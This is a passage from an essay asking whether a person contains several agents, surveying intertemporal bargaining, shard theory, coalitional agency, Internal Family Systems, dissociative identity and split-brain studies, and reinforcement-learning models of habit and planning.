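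A personal rule such as "I don't smoke" is a bargain among his successive selves that solves this problem. Later selves can't punish tonight's self for breaking the rule, but if he smokes tonight, tomorrow's self has less reason to expect that abstaining will lead to a smoke-free week, and so less reason to abstain. Six further evenings of abstaining are worth about 2.6 points more to him than six of smoking, and smoking tonight gains him 1 point. So he does better to abstain if smoking would lower his chance of keeping the rule for the rest of the week by more than about 38 percentage points.

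Ainslie illustrates the point with a thought experiment he developed with the psychologist John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse the cigarette she craves. Nor does she have one if the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today. The cigarette is worth refusing only if her future smoking is still open, so its importance must lie in what she learns about herself from her choice. Ainslie also mentions Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining takes little effort. This fits better with a theory in which a firm rule removes the temptation to make exceptions than with one in which self-control uses up a limited resource.

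To test the effect of combining choices, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a series of five choices, days apart, between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. Students who made all five choices at once took the larger amounts much more often than students who made them one at a time. A third group also chose one at a time, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, and their results fell in between. The pattern was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza. Ainslie and Monterosso found that rats, too, waited for more sugar water when one choice determined the outcome of three trials.

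The rat experiment supports hyperbolic discounting but weakens the case for bargaining, because a rat presumably doesn't negotiate with its later selves. The third group of students is better evidence for bargaining, although they may have taken the remark as a hint to be patient. Ainslie admits that direct evidence is hard to get and that the theory's best support at present may be its simplicity.

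His theory is also less of a coalition model than it first appears, because every interest follows the same formula and competes in what Ainslie calls a single marketplace, with no separate faculty of will. In his 2012 chapter *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, he grants that "we experience ourselves as basically unitary". We could describe the smoker as one agent whose ranking of outcomes depends on the time of day. The hyperbolic curve rules out a single fixed ranking, since none fits his preferences at both seven in the morning and nine in the evening. In the bargaining account, what he does at nine also depends on what he expects his later selves to do. Two smokers with the same rewards and the same *k* might differ only in whether they count New Year's Eve as an exception, and the one who does would smoke. Someone who read every reward and discount rate from their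 brains still couldn't tell which one that was, and Ainslie accepts this loss of prediction as a consequence of his theory.

### Simple parts and learned parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, divided the mind much more finely in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Each of his agents does one job so simple that it requires no mind, and has almost no information beyond when to start and stop. When a child plays with blocks, for example, an agent called Builder makes towers by activating others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, while an agent called Wrecker knocks towers down.

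Minsky thought that conflicts between such agents usually move up to the agents above them. Builder and Wrecker both work for a higher agent, Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. The longer Builder and Wrecker remain in conflict, the weaker Play becomes against its rivals, until the child leaves the blocks and goes to dinner without any agent having to judge between building and wrecking. Minsky meant this as a theory of how minds really work, though he supported it mainly with everyday observations and thought experiments. His agents are simple enough to avoid the regress of agents inside agents, but that simplicity may also keep their aims from counting among the child's values.

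Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), starts with parts almost as simple, which become more complex through learning. When a baby drinks juice, the sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as those for reaching for a nearby cup. With repetition these form a shard, a set of computations that similar past rewards have shaped and that becomes active in similar situations. At first the shard is little more than a reflex. Later it can use the brain's model of the world to favour plans likely to lead to juice, such as walking to the kitchen. Each active shard makes a plan more or less likely to be chosen, and their combined influence determines what the person does. On this account, the smoker's craving shard might be strong when he has a drink in the evening,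 and his health shard might be strong in a doctor's waiting room.

Pope and Turner did not treat shards in general as full subagents. The wiki entry *Shard Theory* on the forum LessWrong goes further, claiming that shards in large neural networks can become sophisticated enough for us to model them as negotiating with each other. It offers this as a possible explanation of akrasia. In a critique also titled *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences that may make the learning of values less local. For instance, a man who quits smoking after reading one article has changed what he wants in many situations at once, without ever having had a bad experience with a cigarette.

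Pope and Turner's shard theory and Steven Byrnes's account of a single planner both start from desires that reward has shaped piece by piece. In Byrnes's account, one planner consults all of these desires, whereas shard theory groups them into shards by the situations that activate them. Both may describe much the same brain. The shards are additional agents only if they do their own planning or respond to what other shards are likely to do.

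### Agents made of agents

Some AI safety researchers see the division of a person into parts as one instance of a wider pattern. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit describes superagents made up of subagents and argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of them. He wants a theory that treats the whole and its parts as the same type of object, so that the same mathematics applies at each level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also be rich enough to describe real situations and should represent its objects as having intentions. Kulveit knew of no theory that met all these requirements. His proposal describes what a theory of coalitions would need, but it gives no evidence that a person is a coalition.

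Richard Ngo's coalitional agency, proposed in 2025, is a rough attempt at such a theory. Ngo defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. How many subagents a person has depends on how much consistency we require. A strict standard gives many small subagents, perhaps with beliefs and desires about a single object, while a loose one gives a few as broad as an ideology.

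Ngo worries about parts that gain by misrepresenting themselves. If a brain averaged its parts' desires, weighted by their stated strength, the smoker's craving part would benefit from exaggerating. He therefore suggests arrangements in which parts benefit from honesty. The parts would bet on their predictions, as in a prediction market. They would bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, so a part that overstated the reward would lose by it. They would also vote on which goals to use in judging plans. Ngo calls this work vague and tentative. One reader replied that a single agent could listen to several viewpoints and act as a coalition of them would want, without being built from them. If so, we could infer little from coalition-like behaviour about how many agents produced it.

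Kulveit and Ngo also treat the regress differently from Minsky. Ngo's subagents consist of smaller subagents. He sees this as a strength, because a theory that works at every scale doesn't need to single out one level as that of the real agent. But we then can't say how many agents a person contains until we choose a level, and someone who wanted to give each of the smoker's parts a say would have to choose one.

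### Parts in therapy

The psychotherapist Richard Schwartz developed Internal Family Systems (IFS), a therapy that divides the mind into parts. He began as a family therapist in the 1980s and came to treat his clients' inner conflicts as he treated conflicts between relatives. In IFS, some parts, called exiles, carry painful memories and feelings. Managers try to arrange life so that nothing stirs up the exiles, and firefighters act quickly to dull the pain when something does. A craving for cigarettes could be a firefighter. Each part wants to protect the person or to be free of its pain, but may know little about how the person's life has changed since the part took on its role.

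Schwartz adds a Self, which is calm, compassionate and not one of the parts. The therapist helps the client approach each part from the Self, ask what it fears would happen if it stopped, and get its permission before turning to the exile it protects. The parts settle their conflict when the exile gives up its burden and the protectors no longer need to be so extreme.

In his essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, begun in 2019, Kaj Sotala tried to explain in mechanical terms why this kind of therapy might make sense. He imagines designing a robot that has to avoid catastrophes. It needs a record of past disasters, a process that steers it away from similar situations, and an emergency process for when steering fails. These correspond to Schwartz's exiles, managers and firefighters, and none of them has to resemble a little person. Sotala combines this with global workspace theory, on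 which many specialised brain processes compete to place information where the others can use it. His subagents influence the person's behaviour largely by drawing attention to their own concerns. Schwartz's parts are useful to a therapist even if nothing in the brain corresponds to them, but Sotala's account is a claim about how the brain works and could be false.

The trials of IFS have been small. Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of either an IFS-based programme or education about their disease. The IFS group ended with less pain and better physical function. A year later they still reported less joint pain and fewer symptoms of depression than the others, but the researchers found no lasting benefit for anxiety or for the disease itself. In a pilot trial with depressed college women, Shelley Haddock and colleagues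 (2017) compared IFS with established psychotherapies. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues (2022) found large improvements among 17 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder, but had no control group.

Even a large and well-controlled trial with excellent results would not show that the parts exist. The pain patients may have benefited from a therapist's attention, from being kinder to themselves or from expecting to get better, and education about arthritis provides less of all three. Haddock's comparison illustrates the problem, because cognitive therapy treats depression by changing habits of thought, without inner managers or exiles. If success proved a therapy's theory of the mind, the success of both therapies would prove two different theories. Clients' reports are also weak evidence, because an IFS therapist asks clients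 to look for parts and helps them describe what they find.

### Do different identities have different memories?

We would have better evidence for subagents if we found that one part of a person lacks information another part has. People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to offer a natural test. They report two or more identities that take control at different times, and often report that one identity can't remember what happened to another. If those identities were agents with separate beliefs, information given to one should not affect the others.

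Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues (2003) tested amnesia between identities in 31 patients, 25 healthy people and 25 healthy people who pretended to have it. One identity learned some emotionally neutral material, and the patient then switched to another. In 21 of the patients, the second identity reported no memory at all of the learning session. The researchers then tested recognition and interference, the tendency of earlier material to disturb memory for similar material learned later. The patients scored no differently from the healthy people who were not pretending, so the earlier material was available to the identity that reported amnesia for it.

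Neutral material might cross between identities even if painful or personal memories do not, so Huntjens, Bruno Verschuere and Richard McNally (2012) tested details from the patients' own lives. They gave 11 patients a concealed information task, which detects recognition from how people react to a familiar item among unfamiliar ones. Each patient took the task in an identity that reported no knowledge of the details, but the responses showed that the patients recognised the details.

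These results count against treating the identities as agents with separate stores of knowledge, at least for the kinds of memory that the researchers tested. They do not show that the patients were lying, because a patient may sincerely feel that a memory belongs to someone else. Huntjens and her colleagues concluded that the diagnosis should describe the amnesia as subjective. Agents can also share all their memories and still have separate aims, as Ainslie's interests do.

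## Do split-brain patients contain two agents?

Huntjens and her colleagues tested patients who reported separate memories and found that the memories were shared. Some people who have had brain surgery for epilepsy show the opposite pattern. They feel like one person, but in experiments one half of the brain lacks information that the other half has.

### The operation and the method

The brain's two hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a band of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When drugs can't control a patient's epilepsy, a surgeon may cut this band to stop seizures from spreading. This operation, a callosotomy, is now rare. Some early patients had a commissurotomy, in which the surgeon also cut the smaller connections between the hemispheres. Both operations spare the structures beneath the cortex. The review *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020)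 notes that one of these structures, the superior colliculus, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends it back to both.

Patients seemed so normal after the operation that the brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the corpus callosum was for. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how he investigated this in cats and monkeys. He cut the callosum and the point where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. An animal learned a task for a reward with one eye covered, and Sperry then moved the cover to the other eye. The animal generally had to learn the task again from the beginning.

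In people, experimenters can send information to only one hemisphere without cutting the optic nerves. The patient stares at a dot while a picture appears to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. A picture on the left goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Touch works similarly, because signals from each hand go mainly to the opposite hemisphere, which also controls that hand's fingers. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak. The experimenter can therefore choose which hemisphere receives a question and which has to answer it.

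Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began using this method on patients in the 1960s. In Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025), the psychologist Michael Miller explains that a typical patient who holds a comb in the left hand with eyes closed can't say what it is, but will comb their hair with it when told to use it. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who was shown the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reported seeing only "dog" but drew a fire with the left hand, and no response combined the two words into a hot dog.

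The hands also sometimes work against each other. In one well-known early story, a patient pulled his trousers up with one hand and down with the other. Such incidents mostly occur soon after surgery, but traces can persist. In a later experiment with J.W., a patient who had his operation in 1979, the researchers discarded a few trials because the wrong hand tried to answer or interfered.

Yet the patients show little sign of a second agent in daily life. They behave normally around other people and report feeling unchanged, and a right hemisphere with its own wishes would have had decades to make them known. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody has systematically observed the patients outside the laboratory. Two agents who share a body, a history and most of their aims might also get along without anyone noticing.

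### Does one agent control both hands?

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the standard account of the experiments. They tested two patients, and both could report whether something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where, equally well with either hand or in words. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the result surprised Pinto so much that he repeated the experiments several times.

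The patients' perception was still divided, and they couldn't tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. One of them was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. How he answered didn't affect these differences. Even when the patients rated their confidence as very high, the way they answered had no effect. Pinto concluded that the operation divides perception and leaves a single conscious agent in charge of the whole body.

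Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that two agents could produce the same results by cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere gives the other a hint through the body. For example, a tiny movement of the eyes or face could indicate where a light had flashed. Such signalling was visible in an earlier experiment with a patient called Joe. The experimenters flashed a digit to his right hemisphere, and as he guessed aloud, his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number. With well-chosen guesses, this method finds any of ten digits in at most four tries. De Haan and colleagues say Joe may instead have known the digit and had trouble saying it.

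Cross-cueing can carry only a little information. Two yes-or-no signals are enough to distinguish four locations, but distinguishing a thousand objects takes ten. If cross-cueing explains Pinto's results, the patients' apparent unity should break down as the number of possible answers grows. A crude signal would be enough for them to report whether something is present and where it is, or to name an item from a short, familiar list.

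De Haan and colleagues discuss two other explanations. Information may cross through the spared structures beneath the cortex, or each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. The review's twelve authors, who include people on both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet show whether these patients have one conscious agent or two. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) describes a patient called DDC who was very poor at matching things across the midline but felt confident that he was doing well. When the task forced him to work slowly and one step at a time, he could combine the two halves. This result fits either view, because he might have done it as one agent thinking harder or as two agents passing cues.

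More recent tests favour the older account. Bekir and colleagues tested three patients in Germany with complete callosotomies. They touched a finger on one hand and asked the patient to show the matching place on the same hand or the other. One woman, TJ, was right 26 times out of 26 when she answered with the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 with the other. She also said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although that hand had located every touch correctly. The other two patients showed the same pattern over fewer trials.

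These results conflict with the idea of unified control over both hands, at least for touch. The vision tests are less informative, because the patients answered only in words, never with the left hand. In March 2026, at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society session *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Miller reported that some of the German patients had taken a version of Pinto's test while a camera tracked their eyes. He found no sign of unified control, but his abstract gives no figures. De Haan defended the single-agent interpretation at the same session. The two groups have studied different patients, so both may be right about their own patients.

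### How much has to be cut?

The German researchers also tested a man called BT. His surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped when a blood vessel became congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Anatomists usually associate those fibres with vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to do well on visual tasks and badly on the rest. He did well on all the tasks, locating 10 touches out of 10 with either hand and naming 4 of the 5 objects placed in his left hand.

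Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, looked for the same contrast in brain activity. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the team scanned four patients with complete sections and two with partial ones at rest, and compared them with 100 healthy adults. In healthy people, activity in the two hemispheres rises and falls together. The complete sections had largely destroyed this coordination, but it looked almost normal in both patients with partial sections, including BT, who had lost about 90 per cent of his corpus callosum.

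Some coordination between the hemispheres survives even when the corpus callosum is completely cut. Another abstract from the group, for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, reports that some sensory and motor networks seemed to remain integrated. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* (2024) attributes similar findings to pathways beneath the cortex.

If the number of agents depends on how freely information moves between the hemispheres, then BT is one agent, and the patients whose corpus callosum was cut completely may each be two. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told the 2026 session that there should be a precise point at which cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. He based this on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal interaction among a system's parts. BT's case is compatible with such a threshold but doesn't show where it lies. His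 brain may also have had time to reorganise itself around the remaining fibres. Researchers first tested him almost six years after his operation, whereas some earlier patients with similar remnants showed deficits when doctors tested them within six months. People born without a corpus callosum often show no disconnection either, so the callosum can't be essential to being one agent.

Ku's criterion of compression would also produce a sudden change in the number of agents. A description of a brain as two agents has to specify every kind of message that passes between them, so it gets longer as more fibres remain. It may be shorter than the one-agent description when no fibres remain, but it is probably much longer when all of them do. Somewhere in between, the two descriptions are equally long. Near that point, one would be only slightly shorter than the other, so the criterion could give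 a count of one agent for one patient and two for another when their brains hardly differed.

### Counting minds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel doubted that there was any right number of minds to attribute to a split-brain patient. In "Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness" (1971), he considered five ways to count them and rejected all five.

| Proposal | Nagel's objection |
|---|---|
| The left hemisphere has a mind, and the right is an automaton | The right hemisphere's responses are too intelligent and purposeful |
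| The left hemisphere has a mind, and the right has stray experiences that belong to no mind | Those experiences are too well organised to belong to no mind |
| There are two minds | The patient behaves like one person almost all the time |
| There is one mind with disconnected contents | We can't imagine what it would be like to have such a mind |
| There is one mind in daily life and two during experiments | A flashed picture changes nothing in the brain that could create a second mind |

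Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits these patients. He thought that ordinary people might also be less unified than they suppose, because their unity too consists of parts working together more or less well. His weakest objection is to the view that the patients have one mind with disconnected contents, since being unable to imagine such a mind is poor evidence about what a brain can do. Pinto's interpretation is close to this view.

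Tim Bayne has defended a different answer, the switch model, in which a patient has only one stream of consciousness at a time, but it moves between the hemispheres. The model accounts well for an experiment by Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry, who showed patients faces made from the left half of one person and the right half of another. Patients asked to name the face mostly named the person on the right, but when asked to pick it out from a set of pictures, they mostly chose the person on the left, whichever hand they used. On Bayne's model, the task determined which hemisphere was conscious. But in some experiments both hemispheres search a display at once, each on its own side, which is difficult for the model to explain. Bayne can reply that one of the searches is unconscious, but that makes the model hard to refute.

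The switch model also shows why the number of streams of consciousness may differ from the number of agents. The smoker could have a single stream of consciousness while his craving and his concern for his health, each with its own values, controlled him at different times. Similarly, a split-brain patient's consciousness could switch between two decision algorithms.

Elizabeth Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), argues that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Each hemisphere supports its own experiences, thoughts and intentions, but neither mind can distinguish itself from the other when it thinks about itself. Each uses "I" for the whole human being, takes the body's actions as its own and remembers the same life before the operation. This view could explain the patients' ordinary lives without assuming that one mind controls everything, and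 it leaves open whether such a person should get two votes. Critics can object that a mistake about how many thinkers there are shouldn't turn two persons into one. Schechter's answer relies on the view that being a person depends partly on how one understands oneself.

### Divided information or divided values?

Even if these patients contain two agents, the two might want the same things. Suppose a surgeon had cut the smoker's corpus callosum, and an experimenter showed the words "shop closed" to his right hemisphere only. His left hand might hang up his coat while his right hand reached for the keys. Both hemispheres want a cigarette and neither wants a wasted trip, but only the right one knows that the shop is closed. The conflict would end as soon as the left hemisphere learned this too. If the right hemisphere wanted to protect his lungs instead, the conflict would return the next time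 the shop was open, even if both hemispheres knew it was open.

We can write this more exactly. Suppose each hemisphere *i* chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

Σ *p*ᵢ(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*),

where *p*ᵢ(*s*) is how likely it considers each possible situation *s*, and *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) is how much it values the result of the action in that situation. Information is divided if the hemispheres have different *p*'s, and values are divided if they have different *u*'s. To find out which, we would give both hemispheres the same information and see whether they still chose differently. If only information is divided, someone trying to read the patient's values from his brain has one utility function to find and no need of an aggregation rule.

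Most split-brain experiments demonstrate divided information. In an experiment published in 1962, for example, Trevarthen rewarded split-brain monkeys for choosing one of two patterns when they saw them with one eye, and for choosing the other pattern when they saw them with the other eye. The monkeys learned both contradictory rules, so their hemispheres chose different patterns even though both wanted the reward.

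The best-known evidence for divided values comes from a teenage boy called P.S., whom Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga described in "A Divided Mind" in 1977. His right hemisphere couldn't speak, but unusually it could spell, so the researchers showed it the key word of a question and let his left hand answer with Scrabble letters. His left hand spelled his name. When they asked what job he wanted, it spelled "automobile race", although he had said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman.

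The two answers concern a goal, and neither hemisphere seems to have lacked a fact that would explain the difference. But many teenagers would name two different jobs if asked twice. The researchers also showed words to one hemisphere at a time and had P.S. rate how much he liked them. On one day the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative, and on a later day the two hemispheres' ratings agreed. He was reportedly difficult on the first day and calm on the second. That suggests a difference of mood, which can come and go without any lasting difference in values. P.S. was also only one patient, and his right hemisphere had unusual language abilities.

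Moral judgement is another place to look for divided values. Miller, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2010), in *Abnormal moral reasoning in complete and partial callosotomy patients*, read short stories to three patients with complete callosotomies, three with partial ones and 22 healthy people. In one story, Grace gives someone a powder that she believes is sugar but is really poison. In another version, she believes it is poison but it is sugar. The listeners said whether her action was permissible. When belief and outcome conflicted, healthy people judged by belief 72 per cent of the time, and the patients 31 per cent. For accidental harms, the figures were 61 and 11 per cent.

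Miller and colleagues suggest that the patients focused on results rather than intentions because their speaking left hemisphere had lost access to a region of the right hemisphere that helps people keep track of what others believe. The researchers also gave two of the patients stories in which someone makes a social blunder, such as insulting a bowl that was a wedding present from the listener. One patient noticed 4 of the 10 blunders and the other noticed 6, whereas healthy people noticed all of them. Spotting a blunder requires understanding what people know, but little in the way of moral values, so this result favours the explanation that the left hemisphere lacked information over the explanation that it didn't care about intentions.

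Neither explanation easily accounts for the patients with only partial sections, who judged the stories as the others did. Scans suggested that their surgeons had spared the fibres from the relevant region, and two of the three had had their operations more than ten years earlier. BT's normal performance on simple tasks therefore doesn't mean that partial sections leave every kind of judgement intact. The patients, unlike the healthy people, had also had severe epilepsy, which could account for some of the gap between the groups. Since all the answers were spoken, the experiment gives no direct evidence of how the right hemisphere would have judged the stories.

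Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017), in *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres*, tested both hemispheres of one patient, J.W. He watched wordless films in which characters helped or hindered someone, then pointed with one hand to the character who was "nicer". When the characters differed only in their intentions, he chose the better-intentioned one 20 times out of 26 with his left hand and 14 times out of 26, close to chance, with his right. In simpler films, where the outcome also showed who was nicer, he chose correctly 8 times out of 8 with his left hand but only 2 times out of 8 with his right.

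The left hemisphere's failure on the simpler films is puzzling, because it had seen the same outcomes. Steckler and colleagues suggest that it didn't treat "nicer" as a moral question. J.W. explained one choice by saying that girls with blonde hair can't be trusted. These results may be the closest evidence we have that two hemispheres care about different things, but a hemisphere could recognise the nicer character without preferring nice characters.

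De Haan and colleagues propose a better test of whether the hemispheres decide separately. A patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining, for example, a particular movement, which a scanner could detect in each hemisphere. Two independent choosers would agree only about a quarter of the time. But this test works best when the patient doesn't care which option wins, so it wouldn't show whether the hemispheres have different values. Two agents with identical values might pick different numbers at random, even though both would choose to avoid pain. To detect divided values, an experiment would have to offer options that matter to the patient, give both hemispheres the same information, and find a disagreement that lasts from one day to the next. The experiments on P.S. and J.W. meet some but not all of these conditions.

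There is also reason to expect the hemispheres to share many values. A callosotomy doesn't divide the hypothalamus or the brainstem, which according to Byrnes help create and correct a person's desires. Both hemispheres also share a blood supply, so hunger and nicotine withdrawal affect them both. The hemispheres could learn different values if they had very different experiences, but in daily life they go to the same places and live with the same consequences.

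### Does surgery reveal two agents or create them?

The philosopher Roland Puccetti argued in 1973 that even an intact brain contains two persons, and that the operation merely exposes them. His view has some appeal, because a surgeon who cuts fibres adds nothing to the brain. But removing something can turn one thing into two, as when the water level in a lake falls and a ridge divides the lake in two.

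Another argument for Puccetti's view comes from people who have lost a hemisphere. They can still talk, plan and recognise their families, so one hemisphere can be enough for an agent. Doctors can also put one hemisphere to sleep with an injection, as they did with the German patients before surgery to find out which side controlled speech. These cases show that each hemisphere might support an agent if it had to work alone. They don't show that each does so when the two work together, just as a company that could survive losing either of its two offices isn't therefore two companies.

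Ku's test for an implementation helps to explain the difference. If *b*ₗ and *b*ᵣ are the states of the left and right hemispheres, the brain's transition rule after a complete section is roughly

*T*(*b*ₗ, *b*ᵣ) = (*T*ₗ(*b*ₗ), *T*ᵣ(*b*ᵣ)),

apart from the senses and the shared structures below the cortex. We can then look for a decision algorithm in each hemisphere. In an intact brain, what the left hemisphere does next depends heavily on the right, so neither has a transition rule of its own. We could still call them two agents who exchange messages through the corpus callosum, but the criterion of compression counts against that. On this account, a complete section may create two agents, and BT's operation probably didn't.

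Everyone's brain divides some information between its hemispheres. When healthy people follow several moving objects at once, each hemisphere independently tracks those in one half of the visual field, yet people experience a single scene. If separate processing were enough to create separate agents, healthy people would also contain two agents whenever they tracked objects on both sides.

The split-brain cases therefore show that one skull can probably hold two decision-makers, but they are weak evidence about how many an intact brain holds, and even weaker evidence about the smoker. His craving and his fear for his lungs draw on the same memories and knowledge of cigarettes, and nothing suggests that they belong to different hemispheres, so if he contains two agents, they are divided in some other way.

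## Do dual-process findings show more than one agent?

Dual-process theories explain people's choices by two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. A lot of evidence supports these theories, but it supports the coalition model only if the two processes have different values. If they are two methods of pursuing one utility function, they don't make two agents, just as a man doesn't become two agents by adding up some bills in his head and others on paper.

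*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) uses the example of a commuter whose partner has asked for toilet paper. Habit would take him straight home, while planning would take him on a detour past the shop, and he can follow only one route. Yet if he gets home without toilet paper, he has just made a mistake, and no part of him has got what it wanted.

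Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the names System 1 and System 2, which he borrowed from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is quick and effortless, and System 2 is slow and takes attention. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. A little arithmetic shows that it costs 5. Both answers are attempts to solve the same puzzle. Kahneman warned readers that the two systems were fictitious characters.

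The labels also combine several contrasts that need not coincide. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, list emotional versus unemotional choice, judgement by similarity versus judgement by rule, and choices that people can explain versus choices they can't. A furious man can still calculate, so we can't infer from his anger which method he is using.

### The poisoned cheese

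Reinforcement learning offers a more exact version of the theory, with three controllers, or processes that can each select an action. Model-based control looks ahead, and model-free control relies on stored values. The third, Pavlovian control, produces built-in responses such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, explains the difference with a case from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. An animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and someone then poisons the cheese. Suppose that a press brings cheese nine times in ten, and that good cheese is worth 10 points and poisoned cheese −20. A model-based controller that knows about the poison works out that pressing is now worth 0.9 × (−20) = −18, and stops. The model-free controller has stored only the number 9 for pressing, with no record that it came from cheese,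 so knowing about the poison can't change it. The number changes only after a press has had its result. If *Q* is the stored value, *r* the reward and *α* the learning rate, a simple rule is

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*).

With *α* at 0.2, the first poisoned meal lowers the stored value from 9 to 3.2, and the second lowers it to about −1.4. The animal has to eat poison twice before this controller assigns the lever a negative value, although no part of the animal likes poison.

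The Pavlovian controller's errors can be even more persistent. Dayan cites an experiment in which food moved away from chicks when they approached it and would have come closer if they had retreated, yet the chicks kept approaching. The tendency to approach food presumably evolved because it usually gets an animal fed.

Dayan concludes that the three controllers can make quite different choices even if they share a single utility function. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post added that, conversely, several utility functions could use the same method of choice. The commenter's dog was afraid of wet tiles and loved steak, so a steak thrown onto the wet tiles would trigger two conflicting Pavlovian responses. We therefore can't infer how many sets of values an animal has from the number of its controllers.

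### Choosing the more reliable estimate

Experimenters can tell planning from habit by making a reward worthless. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it is full or pair the food with illness. They then let it press again without delivering food, so it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing. Rats with moderate training press much less than before, but rats with extensive training keep pressing. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe a related test in which pressing stops producing the food, so a rat that chooses by expected results should stop pressing.

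Brain damage can impair one of the two kinds of control and spare the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum keep responding to the food's new value no matter how long they have trained, while those with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex ignore the new value even after moderate training.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, asked why a brain would have both controllers and how it might choose between them when they conflict. In their model, each controller estimates how likely an action is to lead eventually to a reward the animal wants. The model-based controller searches a tree of possible actions and results. It makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact immediately changes every estimate that depends on it, but each step of the search adds error. The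 model-free controller only looks up a stored estimate, which adds almost no error, but it needs far more experience to make that estimate accurate.

Each controller also tracks how uncertain its estimate is. For each action, the brain uses the estimate from the more certain controller, even if that estimate is lower. Early in training, this is the model-based controller. After long training, the model-free controller becomes more certain about the lever, which is two steps from the food. The model-based controller remains more certain about the last step, when the rat puts its head into the food tray, because a one-step search adds little error. The model therefore predicts that well-trained rats will stop checking the tray for worthless food but keep pressing the lever. It also predicts that rats will keep planning if they have to learn two actions for two different foods, because they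 then have less experience with each action. Rats do keep planning in that case. The evidence about the food tray also supports the model, but less strongly.

This way of settling disagreements suits two estimates of one quantity. Daw and colleagues compare it to the way the brain combines evidence from different senses. If the smoker's craving and his concern for his health served different goals, it would make little sense to favor whichever was based on more certain information. The model's success shows that one utility function can explain a lot of conflict between controllers, but it is weak evidence that animals have only one. Daw and colleagues assumed a single goal from the start, and each experiment used rewards that the rat plainly wanted until the experimenters spoiled them.

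*Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, 2017) also explains the mixture by what each controller does well. A predator stalking its prey has time to plan, but the prey may need to run before it can compare escape routes. Kool and colleagues propose that the brain plans only when the extra reward from planning is worth the time and effort. Their proposal is close to Lieder and Griffiths's resource-rational analysis, in which a single agent uses habits because they take less thought.

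### The two-step task

The standard test for the two controllers in people is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In one version, the player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other ship's usual planet 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

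The rare flights separate the controllers. Suppose ship A unexpectedly lands on ship B's usual planet, and the player wins. A model-free controller credits ship A, because choosing it led to a reward. A model-based controller credits the planet and prefers ship B next time, because B is more likely to go there. The controllers make these predictions about the next choice of ship:

| Last flight | Result | Model-free | Model-based |
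|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet | Treasure | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Other planet | Treasure | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch |
| Usual planet | Nothing | More likely to switch | More likely to switch |
| Other planet | Nothing | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat |

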